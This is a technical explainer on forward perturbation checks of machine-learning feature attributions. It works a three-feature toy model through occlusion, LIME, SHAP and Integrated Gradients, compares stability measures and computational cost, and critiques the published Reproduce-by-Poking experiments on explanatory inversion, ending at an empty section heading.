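# Forward perturbation checks of feature attributions, and how to choose the number of perturbations and the noise magnitude

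## What a feature attribution claims and what a perturbation check asks

A feature attribution scores each feature of an input by how much it contributed to a single prediction of a machine-learning model. The features may be the columns of a loan application, the words of a sentence or the pixels of a photograph. The procedure that produces the scores is called an explainer, and it usually works by running a finished model many times without altering it. For a large model nobody knows the right scores in advance, so people who rely on attributions have to test them indirectly. One such test, the forward perturbation check, changes the input slightly, runs the model and the explainer again, and checks whether the scores stay roughly the same.

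### A model small enough to check by hand

For example, a model with features x1, x2 and x3 might compute the score 3·x1 + x2, ignore x3, and predict class 1 when the score exceeds 2 and class 0 otherwise. At the input (1, 1, 1) the score is 4, so the model predicts class 1. The score is 0 when all features are zero, and from there x1 adds 3, x2 adds 1 and x3 adds nothing. The correct attribution is therefore (3, 1, 0), and its entries sum to the score.

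That answer depends on the starting point, called the baseline. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution relative to a baseline that stands for the absence of signal, such as a black image for an object recognition network. If the baseline moves to (1, 0, 0), the attribution for the same prediction becomes (0, 1, 0), because the score now rises only from 3 to 4 and x2 alone accounts for the rise. Neither attribution is wrong, because each is relative to its own baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, say that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they want researchers to report those assumptions along with the scores. The attribution also depends on which output is being explained. If it is the class instead of the score, removing x1 changes the prediction and removing x2 does not,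 so x1 receives all of the attribution.

Even with the baseline and the output settled, people can read (3, 1, 0) in more than one way. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) observe in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that a list of scores may forecast how far the output moves when each feature changes, rank the features, or only identify the most important ones. An explainer that returned (30, 10, 0) instead would rank the features correctly but forecast the changes badly.

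### How four common explainers obtain their scores

Occlusion removes one feature at a time and records how much the output drops. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and found that the probability of the label "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face. In the small model, setting x1 to zero lowers the score from 4 to 1, setting x2 to zero lowers it from 4 to 3, and setting x3 to zero doesn't change it. The attributions are therefore (3, 1, 0).

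LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, draws random variations of the input and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to the variations closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution scores.

SHAP takes its rule from cooperative game theory. It assigns each feature its Shapley value, which is the average change in output when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time. For a linear model with independent features, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) reduces this to the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average. With zero in place of the average, the formula gives (3, 1, 0) again. For other models, an exact calculation needs the output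 for every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so the general-purpose version, KernelSHAP, uses a random sample of subsets.

Integrated Gradients averages the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each feature, along a straight line from the baseline to the input. It then multiplies each feature's average by that feature's change from baseline to input. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 evenly spaced steps usually approximate the result to within 5%.

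Occlusion with a fixed replacement value and Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline give identical scores every time they run on the same input. Re-running LIME or KernelSHAP changes the attribution even on an unchanged input, as Patel (2026) stresses in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*. Shapley values are unique in theory, but an estimate of them depends on the sample, so *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) treats each attribution as one draw from a random variable. How much this matters depends on the implementation. TreeSHAP, a version for models built from decision trees, computes the values exactly. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared repeated runs on the same input and found no variance for TreeSHAP over ten runs and a variance of 0.007 for KernelSHAP, which is small beside the 0.145 between different models.

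This problem does not appear in the three-feature model. That model is linear, so a least-squares fit recovers 3, 1 and 0 from any adequate sample. With a nonlinear model, each new sample would give a slightly different fit, and re-running the explainer as part of a check therefore mixes this variation with the effect of changing the input.

### Stability and faithfulness

Stability is how little an attribution changes when the input changes slightly. Faithfulness is how well an attribution matches the model's actual dependence on its input. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) found in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that terms vary between papers, so one may use "robustness" for what another calls "stability" or even "fidelity". People tend to assume that an explanation for one case also holds for a similar-looking case, which is unsafe if the explainer is unstable. An unfaithful explainer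 gives them wrong information about the case being explained.

A stable attribution can still change with the input. Sarpong and Commey list a strict version of stability, called Lipschitz stability, under which the attribution may change by at most a fixed multiple L of the change in the input. For the small model with a zero baseline, the correct attribution at any input is (3·x1, x2, 0), which meets this condition with L = 3. When x1 changes, a correct score for x1 must change too. Part of the change in any attribution therefore comes from the model, although Subhash and colleagues note that explainers can also produce scores that change faster than the model does.

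Most definitions of stability also assume that the model treats numerically similar inputs similarly, which *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) disputes. For example, in the small model, the inputs (0.34, 1, 1) and (0.33, 1, 1) are nearly identical, but their scores are 2.02 and 1.99. These fall on either side of the threshold, so there is good reason for an explanation of the class to differ between the two inputs.

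An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the model does, even when the model has learned something wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME gave weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The explanation looked absurd, but it was useful because it exposed a fault in the classifier that a more sensible-looking list of words would have hidden.

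An explainer can have one of these properties and completely lack the other. One that returns (0, 0, 4) for every input in class 1 is perfectly stable within that class, but it gives all the credit to the one feature that the model ignores. Patel saw a milder case after grouping people's ages in census data into bins. LIME's attributions changed, but the quality of its local linear fit stayed essentially constant.

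### Two tests that share a name

Researchers use "perturbation test" for two procedures that measure different things. An output test compares an attribution with a change in the model's output. For example, a tester sets x1 to zero, sees the score fall from 4 to 1, and compares that drop of 3 with the 3 that the attribution assigned to x1. The fixed answer (0, 0, 4) fails this test because removing x1 lowers the score by 3 and removing x3 doesn't change it.

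A forward perturbation check compares one attribution with another. Here the tester raises x1 from 1 to 1.05, runs occlusion again, and compares the new attribution, (3.15, 1, 0), with the original, (3, 1, 0). The tester uses the model's new score, 4.15, only to confirm that the prediction is still class 1. The fixed answer (0, 0, 4) is the same for both inputs.

The output test helps assess faithfulness, and the forward perturbation check helps assess stability. They are easy to confuse because LIME and occlusion themselves perturb inputs to compute their scores, and because "sensitivity" has several meanings. Sundararajan and colleagues use it for the requirement that a feature receive a non-zero score if it alone differs from the baseline and the prediction changes, while Subhash and colleagues use it as another name for robustness.

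### Explanatory inversion

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, coined the term "explanatory inversion" for a failure in which the explainer derives its scores from the model's output, and the scores do not show how the input led to that output. The explainer is like a bank clerk who explains a refused loan by listing the usual reasons for refusal, without opening the applicant's file to find the debt that caused it. The clerk's explanation may read well and may even happen to be right, but it is not based on the file.

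Formally, the attribution is a = f(M(x), x), where x is the input, M(x) is the model's output and f is the explainer's internal procedure. Inversion is the degree to which a depends on M(x). It is greatest when the attribution does not change with the input (‖∂a/∂x‖ ≈ 0) and least when it does not change with the output (‖∂a/∂M(x)‖ ≈ 0). Since M(x) is computed from x, these derivatives make sense only if we treat x and M(x) as independent variables. An explainer that splits the score equally between x1 and x3 fits the definition of maximal inversion. It returns (2, 0, 2) at both (1, 1, 1) and (0, 4, 0), even though x2 produced the entire score at the second input.

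The definition is harder to apply to the explainers people use in practice, because they all use the model's outputs or gradients. For example, occlusion's score for x1 rises one for one with M(x) when written as the output minus the output without x1, but the same score can be written as 3·x1, which does not involve M(x). A correct attribution can therefore look partly inverted or not inverted depending on how one writes the procedure. In their experiments, Tan and colleagues use a separate measure, the Inversion Score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines an attribution's reliance on outputs with its lack of faithfulness.

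They also insist that whether the output determines the scores (inversion) is a separate question from how much the scores move (stability). Yet their proposed remedy for inversion, Reproduce-by-Poking, relies on a forward perturbation check, since it shrinks the score of any feature whose attribution moves under small perturbations. Using a measurement of stability to remedy inversion needs an argument that connects the two.

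The practical stakes are clearest in consumer credit. US law requires a creditor who refuses a loan to state the principal reasons. Under the official interpretation, which Shanklin and colleagues examine at length, these must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". An applicant given inaccurate reasons may spend a year paying down the wrong debt, or may never learn that the lender's records contain an error. A lender could also give a harmless reason for a refusal that was actually based on a protected characteristic. Elsewhere the damage is similar but less visible, as when a developer removes a feature because of a wrong attribution and leaves the real fault in place.

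### The choices inside a check

Shanklin and colleagues describe a faithfulness test in three parts: which inputs the tester compares with the original, what counts as agreement in each comparison, and how the tester combines the results into one number. They rewrote eight published criteria in this form and found that the criteria differ in exactly these parts, which helps explain why they can give conflicting results for the same explanation.

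Their framework covers output tests. One of its conditions is that the assessment of each comparison may use the model only for its scores at the original input and the comparison input. A forward perturbation check also needs the attribution at the comparison input, which requires running the explainer again. Another condition is that the tester may not use the model's scores to select the comparison inputs. Tan and colleagues want perturbations that leave the prediction unchanged, so a tester who discards the others breaks this condition too. Applying the three parts to re-run explanations therefore extends the framework beyond what Shanklin and colleagues do, but it is a convenient way to compare the two procedures, here for feature x1 of the small model.

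| | Output test | Forward perturbation check |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs compared with (1, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (1.05, 1, 1) and (0.95, 1, 1) |
| What counts as agreement | The output falls by the score that x1 received | The score for x1 barely moves |
| How results combine | One comparison, so nothing to combine | Average absolute change over the two perturbed inputs |

Each cell records a choice by the tester, and a different choice can change the verdict. When x1 is set to 1.05 and 0.95, occlusion gives it scores of 3.15 and 2.85. The average absolute change is 0.15, so the explainer fails if the tester tolerates a change of only 0.1. If the tester averages the signed changes instead, they cancel to zero and the explainer passes. It also passes if the tester compares only rankings, because x1 stays first, x2 second and x3 last. If the tester had perturbed x3 instead of x1, no score would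 have changed, and the explainer would have passed under all three rules.

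## Running a forward perturbation check step by step

Reproduce-by-Poking sets most of these choices in advance. Tan and colleagues designed it to work with any explainer by requiring only the model's predictions and the explainer's scores. Its last step adjusts the scores, so a tester who only wants to measure stability can skip it.

### The procedure

1. Run the explainer on the input and record the attribution. Call the score of feature j a.
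2. Add a small random amount to feature j and leave the other features alone. Run the model on the changed input, and keep that input only if the prediction is the same as before.
3. Run the explainer on the changed input and record the new score of feature j.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are n new scores, a₁ to aₙ. Average their absolute differences from the original score to get the deviation, δ = (|a₁ − a| + … + |aₙ − a|) / n.
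5. Divide the original score by 1 + λδ, where λ is the penalty strength.
6. Do the same for every other feature.

The published defaults are n = 3, λ = 0.1 and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation σ of 5% of the feature's value. Every run must explain the same output relative to the same baseline, or the check will wrongly count the effect of a new baseline as instability.

Suppose a tester applies the procedure to occlusion at (1, 1, 1) and the three noise draws are +0.04, −0.06 and +0.02. For simplicity, the tester uses the same draws for each feature.

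| Noise | New score for x1 | Change | New score for x2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.04 | 3.12 | 0.12 | 1.04 | 0.04 |
| −0.06 | 2.82 | 0.18 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| +0.02 | 3.06 | 0.06 | 1.02 | 0.02 |
| Average (δ) | | 0.12 | | 0.04 |

The lowest output among these inputs is 3.82, above the threshold of 2, so all of them stay in class 1. With λ = 0.1, the score for x1 becomes 3 / 1.012, or about 2.964, and the score for x2 becomes 1 / 1.004, or about 0.996. The score for x3 is 0 throughout, so its deviation is 0 and the score stays at 0.

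The original scores added up to the output of 4, but the adjusted scores add up to only 3.96, so the originals are still needed when scores must account for the whole output. Because the divisor is never less than 1, the adjustment can shrink a score but cannot enlarge it, reverse its sign or make a zero score nonzero.

The penalty's strength also depends on the output's units, because δ has the same units. Suppose the small model's output is in thousands of dollars and someone converts it to dollars. The scores become 3,000 and 1,000, the deviations become 120 and 40, and the adjusted scores are 3,000 / 13 ≈ 231 and 1,000 / 5 = 200. The conversion reduces the ratio of x1's adjusted score to x2's from about 3 to about 1.15, although the model and the explainer work as before. A tester can avoid this by first dividing all scores by a fixed reference, such as the standard deviation of the model's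 outputs on its training data.

### When a prediction counts as the same

For a class label, the condition in step 2 is clear. At (1, 1, 1), x1 would have to fall to a third of its value to change the class, and 5% noise will practically never cause that. At (0.34, 1, 1), where the score is 2.02, a drop of 0.007 in x1 is enough. The noise there has a standard deviation of 0.017, so the tester has to discard about 35% of the draws. The discarded draws all lower x1, so the remaining values average about 0.35 instead of 0.34. Near a boundary, the tester therefore mostly checks inputs on one side of the original.

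With images, the tester may have to discard nearly all the noisy copies because the noise changes their predicted class. In an example from *Rethinking Robustness*, uniform noise of up to 0.05 per pixel changed the class of about half the noisy copies of an image, and noise of up to 0.06 changed 85%. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.04, only about 25 copies in 1,000 kept the right class, so a tester would need about 120 draws to get three usable copies. The paper's alternative is to train a small generative network for each image to produce similar images that the model puts in the same class. Training takes about 46 seconds for a 32×32-pixel image.

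The output can also change a lot while the label stays the same. In the small model, lowering x1 from 1 to 0.34 would halve the score but leave the label at class 1. When checking explanations from models that detect attacks on internet-connected devices, Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, therefore required that the predicted class stay the same and that the model's confidence that the traffic was an attack change by no more than 0.05. Tolay drew ten candidates for each of 100 traffic records and kept at most five per record. The perturbations changed only nine continuous measurements out of 39 features, leaving flags and counts alone. Of a possible 500 perturbed inputs, 480 met the conditions for a decision tree and 463 for XGBoost, a model that combines many trees. Two records had no acceptable perturbation under XGBoost and were excluded from its results.

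The condition that the prediction stay unchanged is too strict for regression, where the model's output is a number. Tan and colleagues write the condition as M(x′) = M(x), where x′ is the changed input, even though their tabular experiment is a regression with six features. If we treat the small model's score as the prediction, any change to x1 or x2 alters it. Only x3 can change without altering the output, so the condition, read literally, would restrict the check to the one feature that the model ignores. Decision-tree models are a partial exception, because their output is constant between split points and a small change may not cross one.

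The user therefore chooses a tolerance, τ, and accepts a perturbed input if the output changes by at most τ. *Rethinking Robustness* defines similar inputs this way, with separate limits on the change in the predicted class's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) and the distance between the inputs.

A narrow tolerance distorts the result for the features that matter most. The three draws for x1 move the output by 0.12, 0.18 and 0.06. With τ = 0.1, only the last is acceptable, so δ for x1 falls from 0.12 to 0.06. All three draws for x2 are still acceptable, so its δ stays at 0.04. In this model the correct score for x1 changes by as much as the output does, so its δ can never exceed τ, no matter how many replacements the tester draws.

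A sensible tolerance τ depends on how the prediction will be used. For a model that values houses, it might be the largest price difference that a buyer would ignore. The tester can count the acceptable draws for each feature. If some features have far fewer than others, their deviations partly reflect the tolerance, and the tester needs less noise or a larger τ.

### Other ways to summarise the change

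The deviation δ covers one feature at a time and leaves out changes in the other features' scores. If a model multiplied x1 by x2, raising x2 would also change occlusion's score for x1, and neither feature's δ would include that effect. Most other measures compare whole attributions. They also differ in whether they use the average or the largest change, and in what they divide it by.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, estimate the multiple L from Lipschitz stability separately for each input. They divide the distance between the attributions for the input and a nearby input by the distance between the two inputs, and the largest such ratio is the local Lipschitz ratio. Random draws can miss the worst nearby input, so they search for it with an optimisation algorithm. For one photograph of a dog, they found a nearly identical image that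 changed the model's confidence only from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but changed the explanation drastically. Small nudges make little sense for categorical data, so there they compare each record with real records close to it. They name no ideal value for the ratio and use it only to compare explainers.

The ratio can grow without limit if an attribution jumps. Suppose a model outputs 0 when x is negative and x otherwise, and the explainer returns the gradient. The attribution jumps from 0 to 1 as x crosses zero, and dividing that jump by an ever smaller step gives an ever larger ratio. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) instead uses max-sensitivity, the largest change in the attribution within a radius r of the input. This change isn't divided by distance, so in the example it is 1 for any radius that reaches across zero.

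Without the division, the result depends on the radius. Captum, a library of explainers for the PyTorch framework, uses a default radius of 0.02 and 10 samples, while Quantus, a toolkit for evaluating explanations, uses a noise bound of 0.2 and 200 samples. In the small model, the largest possible change in the attribution is ten times as big at 0.2 as at 0.02. The scale of the features also matters, since a step of 0.1 is small for age in years but large for income in millions. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) deals with this by standardising the features first.

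Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-Based Explanations*, also reject the assumption that a model treats nearby inputs alike. They divide the percentage change in the attribution by one of three quantities, and take the largest result among perturbed inputs with the same predicted label:

- Relative input stability divides by the percentage change in the input.
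- Relative representation stability divides by the percentage change in the model's internal activations. It allows for a model that reaches the same label by a different internal route, but the tester needs access to the model's inner layers.
- Relative output stability divides by the change in the model's logits, and is their option for models whose inner layers are out of reach.

Despite the names, higher values mean less stability. Raising x1 by 4% raises its correct score by 4%, so relative input stability is 1, as it is for x2. The score of x3 is zero, so its percentage change is 0/0 and the tester has to leave it out or add a small constant. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, avoid that problem by dividing the length of the change in the whole attribution vector by the length of that vector, and doing the same for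 the input. Their version gives about 1.64 for the draws on x1 and 0.55 for those on x2, so two papers can report different values of "relative input stability" for the same data.

Someone who reads only the top few features may care more about their order than about the size of their scores. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) defines several measures for comparing two explainers, which work equally well for comparing one explainer's attributions before and after a perturbation. Feature agreement is the fraction of the top k features that both attributions share. Rank agreement also requires the shared features to be in the same position, and sign agreement requires them to have the same sign. These measures range from 0 to 1 (*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, 2023), whereas rank correlation covers all the features and ranges from −1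 to 1.

All of them equal 1 in the running example, but they can be low for trivial reasons when two scores are almost tied. At (0.34, 1, 1) the attribution is (1.02, 1, 0), and raising x2 by 0.03 makes x2 the top-ranked feature.

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent of these summaries, a reliability index. It adds Gaussian noise to the whole input, averages the distance between the original and new attributions over 500 random samples, and calls this average the drift. The index is 1/(1 + drift), so 1 means no change and values near 0 mean large changes. This has the same form as the factor 1/(1 + λδ) by which Reproduce-by-Poking multiplies each score, with λ = 1 and the drift in place of δ, so the index depends on the units of the output in the same way. The choice of distance matters less, since the rankings of explainers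 stayed nearly the same when Sengupta and colleagues recomputed the index with three different distances (rank correlation of at least 0.92).

The table shows these measures for the three noise draws, first on x1 alone and then on x2 alone. The two relative measures leave out x3.

| Measure | Draws on x1 | Draws on x2 | Feature that looks less stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation δ | 0.12 | 0.04 | x1 |
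| Local Lipschitz ratio | 3 | 1 | x1 |
| Largest change (max-sensitivity) | 0.18 | 0.06 | x1 |
| Relative input stability | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Relative output stability | 0.33 | 1 | x2 |
| Rank agreement | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Reliability index | 0.89 | 0.96 | x1 |

Every attribution behind this table is exactly correct, so the disagreement comes entirely from the measures. The measures can also disagree on real models. Myana and colleagues compared variants of Integrated Gradients on the image classifier EfficientNet. IDGI was about eight times as stable as a variant that blurs the image when measured by max-sensitivity (0.0040 against 0.0316). But it was only half as stable when measured by relative input stability, which takes the size of the attribution into account (12.7 against 6.3).

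Tolay's results for XGBoost show a similar split. The attribution's direction barely changed, with a median cosine similarity of 0.997, but in the median case one of the top five features was replaced. The mean and median can also disagree. By the median change in the size of the scores, the decision tree was slightly more stable than a random forest (0.037 against 0.045). When Tolay averaged the changes for each record and then across records, the forest was clearly more stable (0.097 against 0.162), because records with large changes raise the average. It makes sense to choose the measure before running the check, based on how people will use the attribution. Someone who reports the top four reasons for a refused loan needs feature agreement at k = 4, and someone who adds up the scores needs a measure of their size.

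### What a check costs

With d features, Reproduce-by-Poking needs one explanation of the original input and n more for each feature, or 1 + d·n in total. Six features and n = 3 require 19 explanations. If the explainer calls the model 1,000 times per explanation, checking a single prediction takes 19,000 calls. Checking whether the prediction stays the same takes only one call per draw, so it is worth doing before running the explainer.

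For explainers that do not work by calling the model, it is better to measure time. Tolay timed TreeSHAP on 5,000 records, and it took 0.14 seconds per explanation for the random forest and 0.0003 seconds for XGBoost. With 39 features and n = 3, a check of one record needs 118 explanations, which would take about 17 seconds for the forest and a few hundredths of a second for XGBoost.

The number of features matters most for images and long texts. The counts below are for n = 3 and 1,000 calls per explanation, with each pixel or token (a word or part of a word) counted as one feature.

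| Input | Features | Explanations | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan application | 6 | 19 | 19,000 |
| Image, 32×32 pixels | 1,024 | 3,073 | 3.1 million |
| Text of 2,000 tokens | 2,000 | 6,001 | 6 million |
| Photograph, 224×224 pixels | 50,176 | 150,529 | 151 million |
| The same text as 80 sentences | 80 | 241 | 241,000 |
| The same photograph as 196 patches | 196 | 589 | 589,000 |

At 1,000 calls per second, the photograph would take about 42 hours. It can take much longer with some explainers, because they need more calls when there are more features. Occlusion needs one call per pixel and one for the original image, which brings the total to about 7.6 billion calls.

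Perturbing all the features at once reduces the check to 1 + n explanations however large the input is, but the tester no longer knows which feature's change moved the scores. Most of the whole-attribution measures work this way, and they can still take a lot of computation because they usually involve more draws. Myana and colleagues calculate that 50 perturbations of each of 100 images, with 200 steps of Integrated Gradients per explanation, take a million passes through the model. To reduce the computation, they propose using an estimate of how noisy a single attribution map looks as a proxy for stability. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola cut their search from 200 explanations per input to 40 for LIME and SHAP, and tested only a few images of 224×224 pixels.

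Grouping features keeps the results separate for each part of the input. If the tester divides the photograph into 196 square patches and treats each as one feature, the number of explanations falls by a factor of about 256. Occlusion also needs only 197 calls per explanation instead of 50,177, so the whole check takes about 116,000 calls instead of 7.6 billion. However, the tester can no longer see a score move between pixels in the same patch. Patches that follow the outlines of objects reduce this loss, provided the tester fixes them on the original image and reuses them for every perturbed copy. If the software redraws them each time, the features change between runs and their scores are no longer comparable.

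## What the published experiments on explanatory inversion found

The experimental evidence for Reproduce-by-Poking comes from one paper, in which Tan and colleagues measured explanatory inversion with and without the method. They used synthetic tabular, image and text data and ran each experiment with three random seeds. The models include a random forest and a convolutional neural network (CNN), and the explainers include LIME, SHAP and occlusion.

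### How the Inversion Score works

The Inversion Score combines an attribution's reliance on the model's output, R, with its faithfulness, F, which is judged against the features' actual effects on the output. A good attribution has a low R and a high F, so the Inversion Score is the quadratic mean of R and 1 − F:

Inversion Score = √((R² + (1 − F)²) / 2)

For a random forest explained with SHAP, the table gives an R of 8.7% and an F of 67.3%. Subtracting F from 100% leaves 32.7%. The quadratic mean of 8.7% and 32.7% is √((0.087² + 0.327²) / 2) = 0.239, or about 24%. Their ordinary average is lower, at 20.7%, because squaring gives more weight to the larger number.

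Here, the lack of faithfulness accounts for 93% of the sum of squares. The table below shows how the score would change if R or F were different.

| Case | R | F | Inversion Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest with SHAP | 8.7% | 67.3% | 23.9% |
| The same F, with no reliance on outputs | 0% | 67.3% | 23.1% |
| The same R, with perfect faithfulness | 8.7% | 100% | 6.2% |
| No reliance and no faithfulness | 0% | 0% | 70.7% |
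| Complete reliance and perfect faithfulness | 100% | 100% | 70.7% |

Removing all reliance on outputs would lower the random forest's Inversion Score by less than one percentage point. An explainer that ignored the output and returned useless attributions would score 70.7%, even though inversion means deriving attributions from the output. A high Inversion Score can therefore mean merely that an attribution is wrong, and R and F are needed separately to tell why.

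The meaning of R is unclear because an equation in the paper's appendix defines it as 1 minus a correlation, which contradicts the definition in the main text. Under the appendix's definition, the random forest's R of 8.7% would correspond to a correlation of 0.913.

On a separate linear task, Tan and colleagues found almost no inversion. An Inversion Score below 1% requires an R below 1.4% and an F above 98.6%, so both measures must have been close to ideal. This fits the three-feature model, where occlusion, LIME and SHAP all recover the correct scores. It also means that the same explainer can produce little inversion on one model and a lot on another.

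### The planted feature

Tan and colleagues tested whether explainers credit a feature merely because it correlates with the output. They planted a feature that correlated with the output at test time but not during training, so the model had no reason to learn to use it. An explainer that credits this feature seems to be working backwards from the output. They measured how much the Inversion Score rose when they planted the feature, first with the ordinary explainer and then with Reproduce-by-Poking.

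On the small model, such a test could set x3 equal to 3·x1 + x2 in every input, so that x3 is 4 when x1 and x2 are both 1. The model still ignores x3, but x3 now predicts the score perfectly. An explainer that fitted a line to the inputs and outputs could wrongly attribute the whole score to x3, and the test might reveal that error.

SHAP can make the same mistake, depending on how it fills in the features missing from a subset. Some versions fill in values that usually occur with the known features. If such a version draws on the planted data and is given only that x3 is 4, it fills in values of x1 and x2 that produce a score of 4. Adding x3 then appears to raise the expected output, so x3 receives credit. If SHAP instead fills in x1 and x2 without regard to x3, x3 receives no credit.

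### What the 1.8% measures

The average reduction in inversion of 1.8% given in the paper's abstract describes the planted-feature test, not a 1.8% fall in the Inversion Score. Reproduce-by-Poking reduced the rise caused by planting by 0.95 points on tabular data and by 2.19 and 2.39 points in the other two domains, an average of 1.84 points.

On tabular data, planting the feature raised the Inversion Score by about 16.2 points with the ordinary explainers and 15.3 points with Reproduce-by-Poking, so the method removed about 6% of the rise. If the planted feature does expose inversion, Reproduce-by-Poking left nearly all of it uncorrected.

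The Inversion Score fell in all 15 rows, but the score's rise under planting grew in 4 of them. For example, if scores of 20% before planting and 30% after it fell to 14% and 26%, the rise would grow from 10 points to 12. R, which measures reliance on outputs and is the part of the score closest to the original idea of inversion, also went up in three entries of the table. These exceptions are hard to reconcile with the abstract's statement that the method "theoretically guarantees the mitigation of explanatory inversion", and the theorems behind that statement also have flaws.

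Three seeds are also few for measuring such small differences. With three runs, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side of the mean, so a reduction of 0.95 points is distinguishable from zero only if its standard deviation between seeds is below about 0.38 points. The fall in all 15 rows is stronger evidence that the method changes something. If each row were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, the chance of 15 falls would be 1 in 32,768. The real chance is higher because the rows share data and models, but luck is still an unlikely explanation.

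### Whether a penalty of 0.1 could have this effect

Some of the reported improvements are much larger than 1.8 points. In one entry, F rises from 36.8% to 82.0%, which alone would lower the Inversion Score from 44.7% to 12.7% with R at zero. A change this large is surprising because Reproduce-by-Poking only divides each score by 1 + λδ, and the default λ is 0.1.

If all attributions and feature effects lie between −1 and 1, a score can move by at most 2, so δ is at most 2 and the divisor is between 1 and 1.2. The method can therefore change the weight of one feature relative to another by a factor of at most 1.2. Tan and colleagues also tested other perturbation counts and noise magnitudes, but neither setting affects this limit.

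How far F can rise depends on how it combines scores with effects. If F is an average of the effects weighted by the scores, it can rise from 36.8% to about 44% at most, when every helpful feature keeps its full weight and every harmful one loses as much as possible. If F is the cosine similarity between the scores and the effects, the limit is about 45%. Both limits are far below 82.0%.

Even to reach 44%, some scores would have to jump from one end of the scale to the other in every perturbed input. Ordinary changes are much smaller. If a score of 1 changes in proportion to its feature, 5% noise gives a typical δ of 0.04 and a divisor of 1.004. Weights that differ by a factor of 1.004 could raise the weighted average only from 36.8% to 37.0%.

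The attributions may be on a larger scale. For the weighted average to reach 82.0%, the divisors must differ by a factor of at least 4.7, which with λ = 0.1 requires a δ of about 37 for some features. The penalty depends on the output's units, so a δ that large is possible if the scores are in the tens or hundreds. The paper does not state the scale of its attributions, so a reader cannot tell whether λ = 0.1 was a mild or severe penalty. If the scale was close to 1, something other than the published formula must have produced most of the improvement.

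The choice of faithfulness measure also matters. Sarpong and Commey list several that are not equivalent. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the prediction when the tester removes the highest-scoring features, and sufficiency is the drop when the tester keeps only those features. Both depend on which features rank highest, as do the top-k criteria that Shanklin and colleagues examine. In the earlier example, Reproduce-by-Poking shrank the scores slightly but left x1 ranked first, so with k = 1, comprehensiveness stays at 3 and sufficiency at 1. If the divisors differ by at most a factor of 1.2, the method can reorder two features only when their scores are within 20% of each other.

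A third measure, which Sarpong and Commey call functional faithfulness, checks whether the scores add up to the difference between the output and its baseline value. The correction makes the example slightly worse by this measure, because the adjusted scores no longer add up to the output. A large gain in F therefore does not imply a gain on other measures of faithfulness, and it would be useful to see results for the same 15 rows on several of these measures.

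### Whether the model ignored the planted feature

The planted-feature test assumes that the model does not use the planted feature. Occlusion can check this assumption. If a fixed model ignores a feature, removing that feature does not change the output, so occlusion gives it a score of zero, however strongly the feature correlates with the output.

In the small model, for example, changing x3 from 1 to 4 at (1, 1, 1) does not change the output (4), the occlusion scores (3, 1, 0) or the effects of the features. R and F depend only on these quantities, so the Inversion Score is the same with and without planting. Any rise in occlusion's Inversion Score on the same model and otherwise identical inputs therefore means that the model responded to the planted feature.

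A model can respond to a feature even if it was useless in training. Training on limited data often leaves small weights on irrelevant features, and these weights matter more when the features take unusual values. Suppose the small model had learned a weight of 0.1 for x3, which was between −1 and 1 in training. In that range, x3 could change the score by at most 0.1. If a tester plants a value of 20, x3 adds 2 to the score, and an explainer that attributes 2 to x3 is correct. Treating that attribution as a sign of inversion would mistake the model's behavior for an explainer error.

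This difficulty remains with synthetic data, because researchers know which features determine the correct answer, but the trained model may depend on others. A simple control is to shuffle only the planted feature's values among the test inputs and run the model again. If no output changes, the model ignored the planted feature on those inputs, and any credit the explainer gives it is an error. If outputs change, the tester has to measure how much of the credit is justified before calling any of it inversion.

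### Later versions, code and replications

A revised paper or working code could clear up the appendix's definition of R, the missing attribution scale and the planted feature's effect on the model, but neither seems to be available. A February 2026 copy of the preprint listing for Tan and colleagues shows only the original version of 11 April 2025 and no link to code. The abstract on the ICML conference site, also without code, repeats the 1.8% figure but omits the preprint's qualification that it comes from synthesized data. No independent replication appears to have been published.

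*Probing to Refine* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses "explanatory inversion" in a second sense, for a way of training small language models on the answers of larger ones. The method starts from a solved problem such as 5 − 2 = 3 and generates further questions, such as why subtraction is the right operation or how to recover the starting number. The small model also learns from the larger model's answers to these questions. With Gemma-7b as the small model, accuracy over 12 datasets was on average 6.02% better than with the best earlier training methods. Five of the six authors also worked on the 2025 paper, but the training method involves no feature attributions, so its success is not evidence for Reproduce-by-Poking.

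## Choosing the number of perturbations

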